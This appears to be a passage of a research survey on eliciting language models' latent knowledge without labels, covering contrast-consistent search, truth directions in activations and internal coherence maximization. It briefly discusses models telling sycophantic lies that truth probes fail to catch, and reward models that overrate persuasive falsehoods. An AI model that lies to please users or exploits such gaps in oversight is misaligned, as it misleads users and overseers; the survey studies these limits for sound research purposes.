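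The last change was to the instructions in the prompt, with no distraction added. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt with one that asked for literal, careful answers, and with a third that attributed the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". The label-free methods, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate on Chinchilla with either version of the instructions than with the plain prompt. The pattern was less clear on the other two models. A similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral-7B suggests that the information about truth was equally available with every prompt, and that the wording affected only whether the label-free method picked it out. The accuracy of CCS rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 76% with Professor Smith, but a probe trained on labels reached 81% with every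 prompt. Someone without labels would have no principled way to choose the prompt.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected from their accuracies. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes should agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of questions. Agreement above that level means they tend to make the same mistakes. That is surprising if CCS works because of its negation rule, since PCA has no such rule.

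The original results already suggested this. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over the same five models, compared with 70.1% for taking the top principal component of the differences and 70.2% for searching for a direction along which the differences form two clumps. About three quarters of the improvement over zero-shot prompting remains without the CCS loss. In RoBERTa, the top component was 3.6 points more accurate than CCS.

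All three methods use contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that are identical except for the answer. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels most of what they have in common, such as the topic and style of the question, and leaves what changes with the answer. Once the average effect of the answer word is also removed, truth is often the largest difference left, and almost any method that looks for a large difference will find it.

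PCA is less indifferent to consistency than it seems, however. Let $X$ be the position of the "Yes" text along some direction and $Y$ that of the "No" text, both after the averages have gone. Laurito and colleagues write out the variance that PCA maximises:

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confident probabilities. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore already includes a version of consistency, so the close match between the two methods doesn't prove that consistency is useless.

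The difference between the methods also matters in some cases. Schouten and Bloem recorded Llama-2-7b's activations at the full stop after the answer, where the answer word has less influence. On statements about which country a city is in, median accuracy was 98% for CCS and 51% for the top component. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 93% and 53%. The direction for truth was only the second-largest component, and the top component had nothing to do with the answer. CCS did not select the top component because it was not consistent under negation.

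The negation rule can thus rule out features that stay the same across a pair, but it can't distinguish between features that both change with the answer. Schouten and Bloem found a naturally occurring example in COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects on which CCS is hardly better than chance. In one item, a host served dinner to his guests, and the two possible results are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The most consistent direction in the activations separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second most consistent direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

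Their analysis also provides a way to spot unreliable results without labels. It ranks directions by how consistent they are, relative to how much the activations vary along them. CCS gave reliable results on datasets where a single direction stood out, but when several directions scored similarly, its accuracy depended on the starting point. A direction that stands out still may not represent truth, since one that tracks a planted word could stand out just as clearly.

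The exact form of the CCS loss seems to matter little. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) introduces a different loss, which gave nearly the same probe weights as CCS at one setting and showed tentative signs of higher accuracy at another.

### Twenty probes

If many features satisfy the negation rule, running CCS repeatedly might find several of them. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried this on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Each new probe had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so it could not reuse their directions. Across 20 runs, average accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, with one probe trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

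Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to work out which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. In a reply to the post, Burns doubted that these were meaningfully different features. If every true text had the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text (−1, −1, …, −1), a probe could classify them perfectly using any single coordinate. The directions for different coordinates would be orthogonal but carry the same information. More generally, two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions can be divided in many ways.

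Another of Roger's results fits this reading. When he removed the one direction that runs from the average false text to the average true text, both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is one truth feature, which CCS locates only roughly. This is weak evidence, because a commenter produced the same effect with artificial data built to contain two separate informative directions. High accuracy on ordinary questions can't settle the matter. It would be more informative to check whether the 20 probes give different answers on questions where the truth differs from plausible alternatives, such as popular opinion.

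Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets when the more accurate of each probe's two possible labelings was used, as is usual. A CCS score of 75% on such a dataset would therefore be no better than that of an average untrained probe, even though it is well above the 50% expected from coin-tossing. CCS scored clearly higher than 75%. Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors, and that the success of random directions is itself a sign of how prominent truth can be.

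Roger's results on new questions are more damaging to the theory behind CCS. Some of the trained probes had a higher loss on these questions than a probe that always outputs 0.4. They often gave both texts of a pair a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0. Their answers were still mostly right because the correct text tended to get the higher probability. So a probe can be accurate on new questions without being consistent on them, and its accuracy must then come from finding a useful region of the activations.

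### Can the distractions be removed?

Defenders of label-free probing can accept both theorems and still hope that training usually finds the truth feature. The accuracy of CCS on ordinary reviews and simple facts is some evidence for this. Even with "Banana" and "Shed" added, PCA and k-means still found the correct topic on DBpedia in Chinchilla, where the topic was more prominent than the word. But Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, so they doubt Burns's hope that the truth-like features will be few enough to list.

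Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels whatever has opposite signs in the two, including truth. They then clustered the pairs by what remained, such as the word at the end. Finally, they subtracted each cluster's average activations, again separately for the two answers.

In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", the distracting number was 1 for half of the "positive" texts and −1 for the other half, so its overall average was 0. Within the "Banana" cluster, it is 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the cluster's average for those texts makes it 0 and removes the distraction. True and false texts still differ after this step, as long as each cluster contains some questions whose correct answer is "positive" and some whose correct answer is "negative".

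The claims come from CommonClaim, a dataset with many statements that play on misconceptions. The results below are for Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 probes.

| Data and prompt | Labelled probe | CCS | CCS with clusters | Top component | Top component with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random words added | 94% | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Reviews, Alice's opinion added | 85% | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |
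| Claims, plain prompt | 81% | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| Claims, literal instructions | 81% | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| Claims, Professor Smith | 81% | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% |

Clustering recovers much of the accuracy lost to random words. It helps CCS when the prompts include Alice's opinion but barely helps the top component, and it does not change sensitivity to the prompt. Alice's opinion had a milder effect here than in the earlier study. Most CCS probes fell to chance accuracy on the reviews, but only a few tracked her opinion.

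The method works on distractions that are the same in both texts of a pair. In COPA, whether the outcome is pleasant or unpleasant differs between the two texts, as truth does, so averaging the pair would hide this difference from the clustering algorithm. Averaging would also hide what a person would say, for the same reason. Laurito and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating.

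### Is there a single truth direction?

All this assumes that a model has a single direction for truth, which a good enough method could find. Researchers have tested this assumption with probes trained on correct labels, which show the best that label-free methods could be expected to do. If a direction learned from those labels in one setting fails in another, there is no single direction for a label-free method to find.

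Evidence on how consistently models represent truth is mixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that truth probes generalise well and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across a statement and its negation. But Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that truth representations deteriorated when they made superficial changes to how a statement was presented. This held across probing methods, model families and datasets, and being able to answer a benchmark question correctly did not make a model's representation of the answer more robust.

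Researchers disagree partly because they probe different layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4 of 32, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of this kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce the same results. In the middle layers, the same training produced a direction that worked for both kinds of sentence. Someone who tested only an early layer on unnegated sentences would have missed the problem.

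The direction also changed with the task and the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best direction was almost orthogonal to the best direction without the question. A probe trained on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, barely above chance, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For arithmetic with three operations, true and false equations were hard to separate at all. The models have only 2 to 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

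In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile such findings. They propose that a model has some directions that track truth in nearly every domain, others that track it in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four, but nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

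To collect examples of sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science questions, asked again after a supposed expert had stated an answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's view. Some of these may not be lies, since a claim from someone with a doctorate in the subject is a reason to reconsider. But missing information alone does not explain the failure, because a probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, including sycophancy. The researchers could also extract five mutually orthogonal directions that each worked across all the domains, which makes Roger's 20 probes seem less strange.

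Training on human preferences may make the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the version trained for chat. The other models Ying and colleagues compared showed the same tendency. The usual directions transfer worst to cases where the model tells people what they want to hear, which is where an overseer would most want a truth probe. Labels from those cases fixed the problem in this experiment. A label-free method could pool contrast pairs from many domains to try to find the same general direction, but nobody could check whether it had succeeded without labels from the difficult domain.

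## Internal coherence maximization: labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) scores a set of labels mainly by how well the answers to different questions fit together, which the CCS losses do not constrain. Wen, Ankner and colleagues proposed the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* in June 2025 and added a version for large datasets in January 2026. Jiaxin Wen had earlier led the study of how RLHF can mislead raters, and the team also included Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS.

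ICM searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. It uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Each example ends in an unfinished sentence such as "I think this Claim is", and the researcher records the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. The search produces a labelled dataset that people can read before using it. Researchers then put the labelled examples into a model's prompt, or fine-tune the model on them, training it further until it gives such labels without seeing examples. CCS, by contrast, produces a probe and leaves the model unchanged.

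### Scoring a set of labels

Let $x_i$ be the text of example $i$ and $y_i$ its label. Let $D$ be the whole labelled set and $D_{-i}$ the same set without example $i$. To test one label, the researcher puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt, adds $x_i$ at the end, and takes the model's probability for $y_i$. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

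$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$$

The highest possible value is 0, when the model gives every label a probability of 1 given the rest. The sum is high when all the labels follow one rule that the model can recognise. But it's also high when every label is the same, because a model given a hundred examples marked "True" gives a high probability to "True" for the next one.

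ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the labels of examples $i$ and $j$ cannot hold together, and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over all pairs gives the number of inconsistencies, and a constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability against them:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}, \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

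Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with statements about lying and honesty, and about hacking tests and writing correct code. As two pairs of opposite comparisons, they might run:

1. Honesty is better than lying.
2. Lying is better than honesty.
3. Writing correct code is better than hacking the tests.
4. Hacking the tests is better than writing correct code.

The probabilities in the next table are invented. Each is the model's probability for one label given the other three, and for simplicity it is the same for all four labels in a given table row. The scores use $\alpha = 50$ and natural logarithms.

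| Labelling | Labels 1 to 4 | Probability of each label (invented) | Sum of logs | Inconsistencies | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True, False, True, False | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | False, True, False, True | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Half reversed | True, False, False, True | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All True | True, True, True, True | 0.96 | −0.16 | 4 | −12.2 |

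The all-True labelling contains two contradictions, and each counts twice because the double sum includes every pair in both orders. Without the penalty, all-True would score −8.2 and beat the correct labelling.

The first three rows obey the rule about opposites equally well, so the CCS losses could not distinguish between them, but mutual predictability can. In the half-reversed row, the labels favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so the model has no single rule to follow. The reversed row follows a single rule, but that rule conflicts with how people normally use "True" and "False". ICM can therefore use the meaning of these words to decide which side is true, whereas CCS needs an extra step to do this. This works less well if the model picks up patterns quickly. After enough reversed examples, it might also give each reversed label a probability of 0.95, and the two labellings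 would tie.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, show what kind of quantity mutual predictability is by comparing it with the joint likelihood, the probability of the whole set of labels:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here the first label is predicted without any of the others, the second from only the first, and so on, whereas in mutual predictability each label is predicted from all the others.

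Their sauce example can illustrate why this matters. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, while mustard with ketchup has 0.175. Mutual predictability also favours mayonnaise, since either mayonnaise answer makes the other certain.

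Now suppose only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both. The joint likelihood is about 0.25 for mustard with ketchup and 0.01 for mayonnaise on both. But mutual predictability still gives mayonnaise the best possible score, because each answer still implies the other. A set of labels can therefore score perfectly even if the model assigns the whole set a very low probability. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar concern about circularity in theories that let beliefs support one another.

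Conditioning on all the other labels also takes a lot of computation. Changing one label changes the prompt for every other label, so the model has to recompute all their probabilities. Qiu and colleagues say this is why ICM is limited to tasks with a few possible answers, such as true or false. Their alternative, which also works for free-form text, repeatedly picks a question and samples a new answer given the current answers to the rest.

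Despite these differences, ICM and CCS may have much in common. In a comment on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher described applying mutual predictability to activations, by searching for consistent labels that a linear probe can predict for examples it wasn't trained on. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that this version performs about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods favouring labels that split the activations into two widely separated groups, which CCS does because of its confidence loss.

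### Searching for the best labels

Wen and colleagues used 2,560 training examples for some tasks. These have $2^{2560}$ possible labellings, far too many to score one by one. ICM instead builds a labelling step by step, with a procedure modelled on simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent solution it finds.

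1. Choose a few examples at random, typically eight, and give them random labels. Repair any contradictions.
2. Draw an example. It may be a new one or one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. New examples that stand in a known logical relation to labelled ones are, for instance, 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable after reading all the other labelled examples.
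4. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
5. Recompute $U$. If it has risen, keep the changes. If it has fallen, keep them with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and on how long the search has run.
6. Return to step 2.

The search starts with eight random labels, a compromise between labeling no examples and labeling all of them. With no starting labels, the model has too little context to understand the task, and its labels are close to random. When Wen and colleagues started with labels on every example, either random or from zero-shot prompting, the search often got stuck. Eight random labels are enough for the model to learn the format, and they contain few enough errors for the search to correct. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions.

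If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, the probability of keeping the change is $\exp(\Delta/T)$. The temperature $T$ falls with the number of steps $n$:

$$T = \max\left(T_{\min},\ \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \log n}\right)$$

Wen and colleagues set the initial temperature $T_0$ to 10, the minimum $T_{\min}$ to 0.01 and the cooling rate $\beta$ to 0.99. They started with $\alpha = 50$ and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search went too slowly. They could decide this without knowing any correct answers.

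The formulas show why a large $\alpha$ slows the search. Every new label adds a logarithm to the sum, and the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. A new label can therefore raise the score only if it makes other labels more predictable or removes a contradiction. Take a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 and which leaves everything else unchanged. The score falls by 5.3 points if $\alpha$ is 50 and by 2.1 points if it is 20. The chance of keeping the label is then:

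| Step | Temperature | With $\alpha = 50$ | With $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 59% | 81% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 5% | 31% |
| 2,560 | 1.1 | 1% | 16% |

With these settings, the temperature stays well above its minimum of 0.01 in a search of realistic length. The search becomes more selective mainly in the first hundred steps, and only slowly after that.

Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions remained if the search only tried to maximise the score, even though $U$ penalises them. With $\alpha = 50$, one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, about the same as a fall in a single label's probability from 0.96 to 0.92. Slightly more predictable labels elsewhere can easily make up for that. In the example about lying and code, if the model gave each label in the all-True row a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.96, all-True would score −8.0, higher than the right labelling,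 despite its contradictions.

The search can also reject correct labels because it draws one example at a time. Suppose the random start marked "Lying is better than honesty" as True. The search then draws "Honesty is better than lying", and the model correctly labels it True. This contradicts the earlier label, so the score may fall and the search may reject the new one.

The repair step handles this by choosing both labels together. It picks a contradictory pair, tries every consistent combination of labels for the two statements, and chooses the one with the highest score. Here it can keep the new label and change the old one to False. The search decides whether to accept the result only after this choice. In the published pseudocode, a repair takes effect only if it raises $U$, so repairs reduce the number of contradictions, but some can remain.

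When Wen and colleagues labelled 128 examples, the search needed an average of 2.0 to 3.9 steps per label, depending on the dataset. Other researchers have had mixed success with the search. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses to user requests, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without the correct answers would not have known when to stop. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used the same values of $\alpha$, temperature and cooling rate across all six models and four datasets, mostly with good results. They ran the search from several random starts and kept the labelling with the highest score. They warn that very different tasks may require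 new settings.

### A version for large datasets

The search just described must fit every labelled example into a single prompt. This works for short factual claims, but one conversation from the data used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The search also labels examples one at a time, and the computation grows with the square of their number. In 2025, Wen and colleagues worked around these limits by using ICM to label only 6,000 conversations from a set of nearly 400,000. They then trained a reward model on those 6,000 and used it to label the rest.

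The scalable version of January 2026 replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. A model can learn from far more examples in training than it can read in one prompt. But following the definition of mutual predictability exactly would require a separate model for every label, each trained on all the others. Wen and colleagues instead leave out a whole group of examples at a time:

1. The pretrained model labels the entire dataset without examples, and a repair step removes contradictions.
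2. The algorithm divides the dataset at random into several groups, called folds. Examples that stand in a logical relation to one another go into the same fold.
3. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on the current labels of all the other folds. This copy then relabels the fold, and another repair follows.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and starts again with new folds.

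With 5,000 examples and five folds, each round would train five models on 4,000 examples each, instead of the 5,000 models that the exact definition would require. The five models can train in parallel and then label their held-out folds in parallel. Related examples share a fold, so a model cannot learn the label of "A is better than B" in training and reverse it for "B is better than A".

The repair step is also simpler. In each set of related examples, the algorithm keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to agree with it. If the model gives "A is better than B" a 0.9 probability of being true and "B is better than A" a 0.6 probability, the first stays True and the second becomes False. Unlike the original repair, this one applies even if it doesn't raise $U$.

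With these changes, the algorithm has no temperature, never computes $U$, and replaces old labels with new ones without an acceptance test. It also starts with zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, the kind of start that often trapped the original search. It targets mutual predictability only indirectly, by repeatedly replacing labels with ones that a model can predict from the other folds.

### What people still have to supply

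ICM needs no human labels, but it needs a sentence that tells the model what the labels mean. For Alpaca, this is the claim that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than the other. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used ICM to label moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", as True or False. Another commenter on the forum post, who was replicating the work, thought much of its success came from words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the research, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people must still describe the task, because the method gives them only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

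Mahbub and colleagues show that the labels can depend heavily on this description. They gave the model survey questions and named a group of people, such as Nigerians or Republicans. ICM then searched for answers that fit together as that group's views. The same question can have different correct labels for different groups, so coherent labels need not express what the model itself believes.

People also have to specify which labels contradict each other. This is easy for comparisons, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. Taken literally, Wen and colleagues' rule allows both to be False, so labelling every comparison False would incur no penalty. Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by always marking one statement in each pair True and the other False. For school mathematics, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be correct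 if their final answers differ.

On TruthfulQA, the contradictions come from the golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that Wen and colleagues required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so ICM must mark all four True or all four False. A model that labels London correctly must then label Saint Petersburg correctly too, even if it has no information about that city's size. This leak of label information may have inflated ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which was 90.9%, compared with 63.0% for CCS.

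Finally, the model must already have the concept and connect it with the task sentence. ICM cannot discover a private taste, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun. A weak model may also lack the necessary knowledge. With OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model that Mahbub and colleagues tried, using examples labelled by ICM gave worse predictions than zero-shot prompting did on three of four datasets.

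When a model knows only part of what it needs, the individual terms of the mutual predictability score can help locate the gaps. Mahbub and colleagues identified the survey answers that the model could least predict from the rest, replaced them with the answers people had given, and reran the search with these held fixed. Replacing four answers this way raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 percentage points.

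Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a response to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that features other than truth can satisfy a consistency rule. Mutual predictability excludes most of the arbitrary labellings in the two theorems, because a model cannot predict labels that follow no pattern. But it doesn't exclude labels that follow a pattern other than truth, if the model can detect that pattern. If the longer response were labelled better in every comparison, the labels would never contradict each other, and a model that detected the pattern could predict all of them.

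## How label-free training compares with human supervision

ICM has matched golden labels on some tasks and beaten the judgements of individual crowdworkers. It has had mixed results against the labels a company collects to train a commercial assistant. These three kinds of human supervision differ greatly in quality, so whether ICM is as good as human labels depends on which labels it is compared with.

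A model trained on golden labels shows roughly how well training could work. Each crowdworker label is one person's judgement of an example and may be wrong. Production-grade labels come from AI companies' larger and more careful labelling efforts. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, they came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employed most of the team.

The correct answers used for scoring also come from different sources. TruthfulQA includes its own. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers had language models write several solutions to each problem and counted a solution as correct only if both the final answer and the steps were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps against the benchmark's worked solution, so the GSM8K labels came partly from a model.

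For Alpaca, the human-trained model learns from noisier judgements than those used to score it. Each training example has only one person's label, while the correct answer used for scoring is the majority view of four people. If each person independently picks the better response 75% of the time, a majority among four people, when there is one, is right about 94% of the time.

In a fourth task, the model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one the man wrote. The bloggers stated their own gender, so the researchers have reliable answers to a question that readers find hard.

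### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They trained on 2,560 examples for GSM8K, 2,560 for TruthfulQA and 2,048 for Alpaca, and tested on 2,971, 1,000 and 933 respectively. The table shows test accuracy. The last three columns are for models fine-tuned on each kind of label.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Human or golden labels |
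|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person each) |
| Author gender | – | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within 1.1 points of golden labels, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. It closed more than 95% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels. The TruthfulQA result deserves less weight because the rules for which answers contradict each other were built from the golden labels. ICM also needed a capable model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA.

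At first, the researchers thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran it on a copy of the data without the labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another possible explanation is that Llama had seen the benchmark answers during pretraining. Wen and colleagues consider this less likely because zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and they had changed the format of the questions. However, the low zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence, because ICM is based on the premise that a model can have learned more than its zero-shot answers show, and that could include memorised benchmark answers.

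On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels beat training on crowdworker labels by 2.5 points. Each crowdworker label was one person's judgement, and the training set has no labels decided by a vote among several people, so the result doesn't show whether ICM's labels are as good as those would be.

The comparison with GPT-4o tests whether a stronger model could replace the human labellers. GPT-4o labelled each example ten times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. Llama learned less from these labels than from its own ICM labels on all four tasks, even though GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human feedback. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as the crowdworkers'. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data GPT-4o was trained on may limit its judgement of helpfulness.

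CCS did much worse than ICM on the three tasks where the researchers tried both, even though they reported its best result across layers and chose the better of its two orientations. Fine-tuning may explain some of this gap, because it can change the whole model, while CCS reads a single direction in an unchanged model.

The author-gender task comes closest to the situation label-free methods are meant for, because the model is much better at it than people are. Five experienced readers were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. Even if their true accuracy were ten points higher, it would be well below ICM's 79.7%. Using the readers' labels as worked examples in the prompt failed to bring out the model's full ability, which is unsurprising because only 53.8% of those 48 labels were correct, so they contained little information about the task. A harder test would use a task where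 people confidently make systematic errors, as in the SmartVault example, because a model can learn those errors.

### From a better assistant to an equal one

The first version of the ICM paper, from June 2025, reported that an assistant trained without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart. The January 2026 version, which used a more capable model, reports that the two tied on average.

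In the 2025 experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models on conversations from the data used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with production-grade human labels and the other with labels derived from ICM. They tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark where a reward model picks the better of two responses. The label-free reward model got 75.0% right and the human-supervised one 72.2%. The researchers then used each reward model to train a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant through 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons, the label-free assistant won 60% of the time.

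The human-supervised assistant was a weak baseline, though. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained for much longer on much more data, won 92% of comparisons against it. Both reward models were also built on the older Claude 3 Haiku, which the researchers call an oversight. The experiment therefore showed an advantage for label-free training in a small, matched setup, but the resulting assistant was far from competitive with the commercial one.

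For the 2026 version, Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet and the version of ICM for large datasets to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these pairs and ran 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. The label-free assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. The researchers suspect that the human labels were especially good for mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

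They also compared the reward models directly on RewardBench, using two models and two amounts of data:

| Model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | ICM on 5,000 pairs against 512 human labels | ICM on 5,000 pairs against 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | ICM ahead by 15.2% | ICM slightly ahead |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | ICM ahead by 6% | Human labels ahead |

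Comparing 5,000 unlabelled pairs with 512 labelled ones makes sense if human labels are scarce and unlabelled examples are easy to get. When both methods had 5,000 pairs, human labels produced the better Claude 4 Sonnet reward model. Much of the difference came from difficult chat comparisons and a mathematics test. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on the mathematics test, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

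ICM improved with the stronger model, but training on human labels improved more. Wen and colleagues explain that a label-free method is limited to the knowledge already in the model, while good human labels can add to it. They still expect label-free methods to do better once models are far better than people at a task. The author-gender result fits that expectation, but these reward-model results don't yet show that trend.

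The model, the algorithm, the amount of data and the scoring method all changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions, so the weaker result in 2026 doesn't show that the 2025 result was wrong. But the newer evidence, which comes from a stronger model, suggests that label-free training roughly matches human supervision rather than outperforming it.

In both versions, a production reward model scored the assistants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 2025 and Claude 4 Opus's in 2026. These scores measure how well an assistant meets the standards Anthropic uses to train its own products. They can't show whether the assistant's answers are more often true, because a reward model can learn the systematic errors in its training labels. If it overrates a persuasive falsehood, it will do so whichever assistant wrote it.

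### Predicting what groups of people think

In June 2026, Mahbub and colleagues compared ICM with human labels on questions of value and opinion. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B to label examples of a group's views, then put the labeled examples in the prompt of the model's chat version. For comparison, they prompted it with the same examples, using the group's actual majority answers as golden labels.

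| Dataset | What the model predicts | ICM's labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey answers by country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Survey answers by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which response a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Written answers reflecting a political group's views (scored out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

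ICM performed almost as well as golden labels on all four datasets, even though some of ICM's labels were wrong. Labels that were just as accurate but less coherent scored about eight points lower on the two survey datasets.

Results for some groups differed from the averages. ICM's examples did not significantly improve predictions over zero-shot prompting for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. On the international survey, only the largest of the six models recovered all of the benefit of golden labels, while most of the smaller ones recovered between half and two thirds.

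The large gain for Nigeria from adding four human labels depended on which questions people labelled. Accuracy reached 70% when they labelled the questions where ICM was least certain, but only 42% when they labelled random ones. An overseer who can get a few labels may therefore do better by combining them with a label-free method than by using either alone.

These experiments can't show that ICM surpasses human judgement, since the correct answer is by definition what most people in the group said. They also use only small sets of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues found simpler methods that match ICM in small tests. They think ICM may do worse than golden labels when the training set is large, but they haven't tested this.

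### Learning from a weaker teacher

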